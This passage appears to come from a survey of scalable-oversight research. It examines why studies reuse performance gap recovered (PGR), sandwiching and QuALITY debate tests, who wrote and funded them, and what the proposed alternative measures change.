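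A high PGR can be evidence of progress on scalable oversight under the broad definitions of the term. Under the narrow definition, it is no evidence that the overseer has improved, because the weak labels stay the same throughout the basic experiment. Judge accuracy in a debate measures the overseer, but it doesn't show what a model trained on the judge's verdicts would learn.

Researchers don't apply the distinction consistently. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* gives weak-to-strong generalization its own entry, but that entry lists Engels and colleagues' paper *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*.

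Radhakrishnan recommends treating the two as one research direction and testing each kind of method against the other. The methods can also be combined. For instance, a human rater choosing between two of a model's answers could first ask the model to criticise both, which strengthens the rater's oversight. Developers could then train a reward model only on the choices the rater was confident about, which is meant to help the model generalise from imperfect labels.

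The forum user also asked why anyone would use a weak model's labels if the strong model wasn't deceptive and could supply its own. One person replied that weak-to-strong generalization is a phenomenon and a research area within scalable oversight. They said it becomes a technique only when someone specifies how people give demonstrations and how the AI system learns from them. They thought the weak teacher should eventually be a human, and that a trusted weak model could at most supply some extra training data.

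## Why researchers reuse these measures

Researchers report the same scores even when they disagree about what a high score would show. Many explain where they found a measure and why they used it, which helps readers tell whether they chose it because it tracks good oversight or because it was easy to use.

### Thirteen papers and their authors' reasons

The table lists 13 papers from 2022 to 2026 that use performance gap recovered (PGR), sandwiching or QuALITY. They are experiments from the preceding sections that either introduced one of these measures or took it from identifiable earlier work. The list is incomplete, and selecting for traceable borrowing makes reuse look more common than it is across the field. The table is therefore more useful for seeing the reasons researchers give for reusing a measure than for estimating how many do so.

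| Paper | Measure | Taken from | Reason for the choice | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | QuALITY | Dataset by several of the same people | A long text gives its readers an advantage over a hurried judge | Arguments make judges more accurate |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | QuALITY | The one-turn study | Writers in the one-turn study had not answered each other | Arguments and replies make judges more accurate |
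| Bowman and colleagues | Sandwiching on MMLU and QuALITY | Cotra's proposal | Existing answer keys made the experiment simpler | People with the model beat both people and model alone |
| Michael and colleagues | QuALITY | Cotra; Bowman and colleagues | Judges cannot guess the answers, and there are plenty of unfamiliar questions | Judges come close to expert accuracy |
| Radhakrishnan | QuALITY | Joint research plan with New York University (NYU) | A hidden text is easier to get working with current models | Judge beats one who sees no speeches |
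| Burns and colleagues | PGR | Their own definition | It gives the share of the gap that weak labels recover | PGR of 1 |
| Khan and colleagues | QuALITY | Michael and colleagues; Radhakrishnan | Debate had not helped when judges had the same information | Debate beats consultancy and no help |
| Kenton and colleagues | QuALITY and other tasks | Khan and colleagues | Model judges cost less than people and allow faster repeats | Judge beats one without the text, and ideally matches one with it |
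| Arnesen and colleagues | QuALITY | Michael and colleagues; Khan and colleagues | The answers are known, but the judge cannot find them alone | Accuracy rises as debaters improve |
| EleutherAI | PGR | Burns and colleagues | Replication with open models | New methods beat plain training |
| Shi and colleagues | PGR | Burns and colleagues | Other researchers commonly use it | Student reaches the ceiling |
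| *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | PGR | Burns and colleagues | It belongs to the established evaluation procedure | New method beats earlier ones |
| Wen and colleagues | PGR | Burns and colleagues | A server can grade the outcome | PGR of 1 |

The only number in the last column is a PGR of 1, the nominal top of the scale. The other entries are comparisons with a baseline or a reference score, and none is a level at which a method would be good enough to rely on.

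Two of the weak-to-strong papers reuse measures mainly because earlier work used them. Shi and colleagues call PGR "a commonly adopted criterion", and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* follows the evaluation procedure of earlier work. Shi and colleagues also say that a higher PGR means the strong model shows more of its full potential. But three of their four best PGR scores are above 100%, so their ceiling can't be the model's full potential.

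Shi and colleagues also changed the floor by using ready-made chat models as supervisors, because these were simpler to set up and wrote more natural answers. These are sensible reasons, but the resulting scores are not on the same scale as those of Burns and colleagues, even though both use the same formula.

### How QuALITY became the usual debate test

Julian Michael says in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that repeatable test settings are hard to devise. One difficulty, explained in the NYU study, is that people who judge many questions on one topic gradually learn it, while a judge must not know the answer in advance and should ideally know little about the topic.

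Researchers reuse QuALITY for validity as well as convenience. The experiment would fail if the overseer already knew the answer, and QuALITY avoids this because every story is new to them. Michael and colleagues let each person judge only one question per story and asked for a probability before the debate began. In 91% of debates, that probability was between 45% and 55%, so judges usually started with almost no idea of the answer.

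They also argue that hiding the story from the judge imitates judging very knowledgeable systems better than giving the judge 90 seconds with it, as Parrish and colleagues did. But they acknowledge that better information is only one kind of advantage.

At Anthropic, Ansh Radhakrishnan wanted to find out whether models at the level of Claude 2 were good enough for debate research, and the first step was to pick a task that seemed suitable. According to *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, having a weaker model judge a stronger one is probably more relevant to the eventual problem, but Anthropic started with hidden-text experiments because they were more likely to work with the models of the time.

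Khan and colleagues came to QuALITY after failing with other tasks. They had first tried debates in which the judge and debaters had the same information, hoping to beat the judge's accuracy when it answered alone. Dan Valentine, one of the authors, explained in an online discussion why this hadn't worked:

- Judges weaker than GPT-4 were not good enough to benefit.
- When GPT-4 could already answer the questions well, reading a debate mostly added noise to its decision.
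- When GPT-4 answered badly, the debaters, which were also copies of GPT-4, could not make sound arguments.

The team spent only a few weeks on these attempts, and Valentine doesn't consider them strong evidence against debate.

The move to QuALITY also changed the recommended baseline. For debates with shared information, Khan and colleagues recommend comparing debate with the same model answering alone, helped by solved examples or written reasoning. For debates about a hidden text, they recommend consultancy. A well-prompted model is hard to beat, but Kenton and colleagues consider consultancy a weak baseline, so researchers who moved to QuALITY and followed this advice would have an easier comparison as well as a more manageable task.

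A test is weaker evidence for a method if researchers chose it because the method works on it. Suppose debate helps on two kinds of task out of ten, and researchers abandon the other eight. Debate would then appear to succeed on every task with many published experiments, even though it fails on most tasks. Khan and colleagues reduced this problem by discussing their other attempts in an appendix. Valentine agrees that QuALITY is a narrow domain and wants someone to check whether judges become more accurate on other datasets as debaters become more persuasive.

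Valentine also proposed a test that could count against debate. Once a model much stronger than GPT-4 existed, it could debate in front of a GPT-4 judge with no hidden text. If the judge did not improve on tasks where the stronger model was far ahead, Valentine would think less of debate. The 2026 experiments by Elasky and colleagues are broadly similar but use other models, and debate helped in three of their five pairings.

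### Shared authors, materials and funders

Many of the papers have authors in common:

| Researcher | Work on these measures |
|---|---|
| Samuel Bowman | QuALITY dataset; both studies by Parrish and colleagues; Bowman and colleagues; Michael and colleagues; Khan and colleagues |
| Vishakh Padmakumar | QuALITY dataset; two-turn study by Parrish and colleagues; Michael and colleagues |
| Ethan Perez | One-turn study by Parrish and colleagues; Bowman and colleagues; Khan and colleagues |
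| Ansh Radhakrishnan | *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*; Khan and colleagues |
| Julian Michael and David Rein | Michael and colleagues; Arnesen and colleagues |
| Jan Leike | Burns and colleagues; Wen and colleagues |
| Jan Hendrik Kirchner | Burns and colleagues; Wen and colleagues; Chen and colleagues |

Bowman co-wrote five of the eight QuALITY papers in the sample and also helped draft the research plan behind Radhakrishnan's experiments. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind are the clearest case of outsiders adopting the test, and even they started from questions and prompts that Khan and colleagues had used.

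PGR spread more widely. Of the four papers in the sample that took it from Burns and colleagues, only Anthropic's agent study shares authors with the original. The others came from EleutherAI, from Fudan University and two Shanghai institutes, and from Alibaba. OpenAI's published code helped because a new team could copy the whole procedure without knowing anyone who had designed it. The Alibaba team built its data preparation and model training on that code and kept the default settings.

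Michael and colleagues knew that two debate studies on QuALITY had found no benefit, and two of them had worked on those studies. They responded as a research group should, by changing the features they suspected of causing the null result. Still, because some authors worked on more than one of the eight studies, the studies do not reflect eight independent decisions to use QuALITY.

Debate researchers also built on each other's tools and transcripts, which made it easier for the next team to stay with QuALITY. Khan and colleagues modelled their quotation-verifying tool on Radhakrishnan's. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the NYU team's transcripts of human debates, though this improved its debating less than they had hoped. In early work on their own debaters, Arnesen and colleagues used the NYU transcripts and Khan and colleagues' transcripts of GPT-4 debates.

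Open Philanthropy, where Ajeya Cotra worked when she proposed sandwiching, helped fund the NYU debate study. Eric and Wendy Schmidt and the US National Science Foundation also supported it, and OpenAI provided credits and access to GPT-4. This support is weak evidence that any funder wanted a particular measure.

In one case, the rules of a research programme affected the measurement. Anthropic uses models with openly available weights for all projects in its Fellows Program, which is one reason the April 2026 study used two small Qwen models. Those models' scores became the floor and ceiling for performance gap recovered (PGR).

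### What the proposed alternatives replace

Some of the researchers who used judge accuracy also looked for measures that don't need an answer key. Khan and colleagues rated debaters by persuasiveness, using the Elo system familiar from chess. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win a share of debates equal to

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

For example, GPT-4-Turbo had a rating of 141 when choosing the best of 16 arguments, and GPT-3.5 had a rating of −60 using the same method. The formula predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would win about 76% of debates between them, and the calculation doesn't require knowing the right answers.

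However, a persuasive system isn't necessarily truthful. Khan and colleagues still needed the QuALITY answer key to find out whether better debaters made judges more accurate. The ratings also came from AI judges and did not fully match results with human judges, who did about equally well with debates by GPT-3.5 and by a version of Claude 2.1 rated 139 points higher. The researchers concluded that people and language models probably find different things persuasive.

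The agent score difference (ASD) is a more radical alternative because it measures the AI system's incentive to be honest instead of the quality of the judge's verdicts. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues name five earlier debate studies that relied on judge accuracy, all of which are in the sample above. They published a software library to encourage people to use ASD. To test a new oversight method with the library, a researcher writes the method's rules in a standard format, chooses the models and a dataset with known answers, and runs the test.

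Even critics of the usual measure tried to make their own convenient. They also tested it on GSM8K, another widely used dataset with an answer key. They warn that methods that do well in such experiments might work only on subjects where someone knows the truth, a limitation ASD shares with judge accuracy.

The two debate studies from 2026 made a smaller change by using macro-F1 or the Matthews correlation coefficient instead of accuracy. Both measures still compare verdicts with known answers and don't show what an AI system would gain by lying.

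The closest thing to a replacement for PGR is a score that Chen and colleagues used in August 2026. It keeps PGR's formula but changes the ceiling. However, they applied it to safety benchmarks, not weak supervision.

### The same ratio without any oversight

Huai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHPOBench*, use the same ratio to score AI agents that tune machine-learning experiments. The agents adjust hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that people normally fix before training a model. Each of the 30 tasks comes from a published research project. The agent sees the result of a baseline run, then gets five chances to change the settings. Its score is

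(final result − baseline result) / (published result − baseline result)

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average, 0.41, while choosing settings at random scored −0.03. The benchmark involves no weak overseer, and the published result has nothing to do with human expertise or correct labels. Its tasks use different metrics, so the results needed a common scale, and a ratio of this kind can combine them whatever they measure. Yining Zheng of Fudan University is an author of both this benchmark and the weak-to-strong paper by Shi and colleagues, but anyone averaging results in different units could arrive at the same formula.

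Huai and colleagues also protect the score against two of the problems that affect PGR. They check that the published result is better than the baseline, so the denominator cannot be zero or negative. They limit each score to between −1 and 1, so a single task with a tiny gap cannot dominate the average. For example, if the gap is 1 point and an agent makes the result 5 points worse, its score is −1 instead of −5.

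Limiting the scores discards information. Three agents averaged exactly −1 on the two graph-learning tasks, so they hit the lower limit on both, and their scores can't show which of them did the most damage. Limiting PGR in the same way would hide similar information about harmful methods, along with the scores above 1 that reveal a weak ceiling.

The benchmark has another measure, which for most metrics is the final result divided by the published one. Sonnet averages 79.5% on it. This measure differs from the share of the gap closed mainly because it also counts the starting point. If a baseline of 70 rises to 74 and the published result is 80, the agent has closed 40% of the gap but reached 92.5% of the published result. Reporting both makes it easier to tell how much of a result came from the agent and how much from the baseline.

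### Why starting again is expensive

Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging", and the debate experiments show that even a simple measure can take a lot of work. Michael and colleagues needed nearly a year to get from their first pilots to their final results, even though the dataset already existed. Khan and colleagues spent five weeks on seven smaller experiments with people before their main test, and their annotators spent more than a thousand hours judging.

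A team that chose a different dataset would need to write new questions, confirm that they have clear answers, check that judges can't guess them, measure how accurately informed readers answer them, and rewrite the prompts. Its results would then be hard to compare with existing ones. A team that stays with QuALITY avoids most of this work, and its results give the next team more to compare with, which is another reason to stay. Researchers can therefore settle on one dataset even if none of them thinks it is the best possible test.

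AI agents probably strengthen this tendency when a computer can calculate the measure. In the August 2026 study, an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the experimenters paid human researchers $150 an hour. Chen and colleagues don't consider their comparison of the two groups' methods direct, because the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. But the difference in cost still makes automatically graded problems attractive, because thousands of cheap attempts are much less useful if an expert has to spend an hour judging each one.

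Wen and colleagues conclude that designing evaluations is becoming the main bottleneck in alignment research. They want metrics on which agents can reliably make progress without overfitting to quirks of the particular test. A metric with these useful properties could still be a poor guide to overseeing a superhuman system.

### The case for convenient common measures

The best reason to reuse these measures is that doing so lets researchers check one another's work. For example, several earlier methods fitted the same procedure, so *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* could test five loss functions with the same models and data. A loss function is the formula that measures how wrong a model's predictions are during training.

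One of the five, an adaptive loss, had the highest PGR on the science questions in SciQ, 60%, when Qwen-1.8B was the supervisor. With GPT-2 as the supervisor, its PGR fell to 32%, the lowest of the five and well below the 46% for plain training. Separate papers using different models and datasets could each have reported success for their own loss function, and readers could not have seen how unstable the ranking was.

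Shared questions also helped researchers compare the causes of errors. The teams led by Michael and by Khan both read transcripts of sessions that judges got wrong and used nearly the same categories to label what had happened. A session could have several labels.

| Cause of a wrong verdict | Human experts, Michael and colleagues | AI experts, Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy: judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 52% | 74% |
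| Debate: debater with the right answer used evidence poorly | 46% | 67% |
| Debate: judge overlooked something important | 38% | 25% |

For each method, the most common cause of errors was the same in both studies. This gives later researchers something specific to work on, such as training debaters to choose better quotations. The percentages are harder to compare, because different people did the labelling and Michael and colleagues had far fewer errors to examine.

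Reuse also made it easier to find flaws in the experiments. Arnesen and colleagues could show that much of debate's advantage over consultancy came from reading both sides, because they used the same dataset and a similar procedure. Valentine reports that the team also gave the NYU transcripts to a GPT-4 judge. GPT-4 was more accurate on debates than on consultancies, and it also agreed with the human judges much more often on debates. This check took little effort because the transcripts already existed.

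Results from studies that use the same questions are not necessarily comparable. For example, the studies may use different ceilings for human judges. Khan and colleagues cite an accuracy of 89% for people who had read the text, while Michael and colleagues estimate 92.5% from debaters' opinions about whether the official answers were right. With a floor of 50%, the NYU judges' accuracy of 84% gives a PGR of 0.87 with the lower ceiling and 0.80 with the higher one.

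When researchers all use the same test, they can also all miss the same problem. In the QuALITY experiments, judges start with no strong opinion about the answer, so researchers would learn nothing about debates on politics or religion from ten more studies of the same kind. Debaters can also settle many QuALITY questions with a few quotations. Michael and colleagues note that some knowledge, such as an expert's intuition built up from thousands of cases, may not have such a compact justification. A debater relying on that kind of knowledge might be right but have no evidence short enough to show the judge.

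Radhakrishnan proposed an experiment that would keep the benefits of common tests while checking for this problem. Researchers would train debaters and a judge together on several tasks with known answers, then freeze the judge and continue training only the debaters on a task the judge had never seen. If the judge's verdicts on the new task became reliable as the debaters improved, that would be evidence that the judge had learned to evaluate arguments and had not just learned patterns in one dataset. Radhakrishnan regarded finding more tasks as the crucial next step, because researchers could not run this experiment with QuALITY alone.
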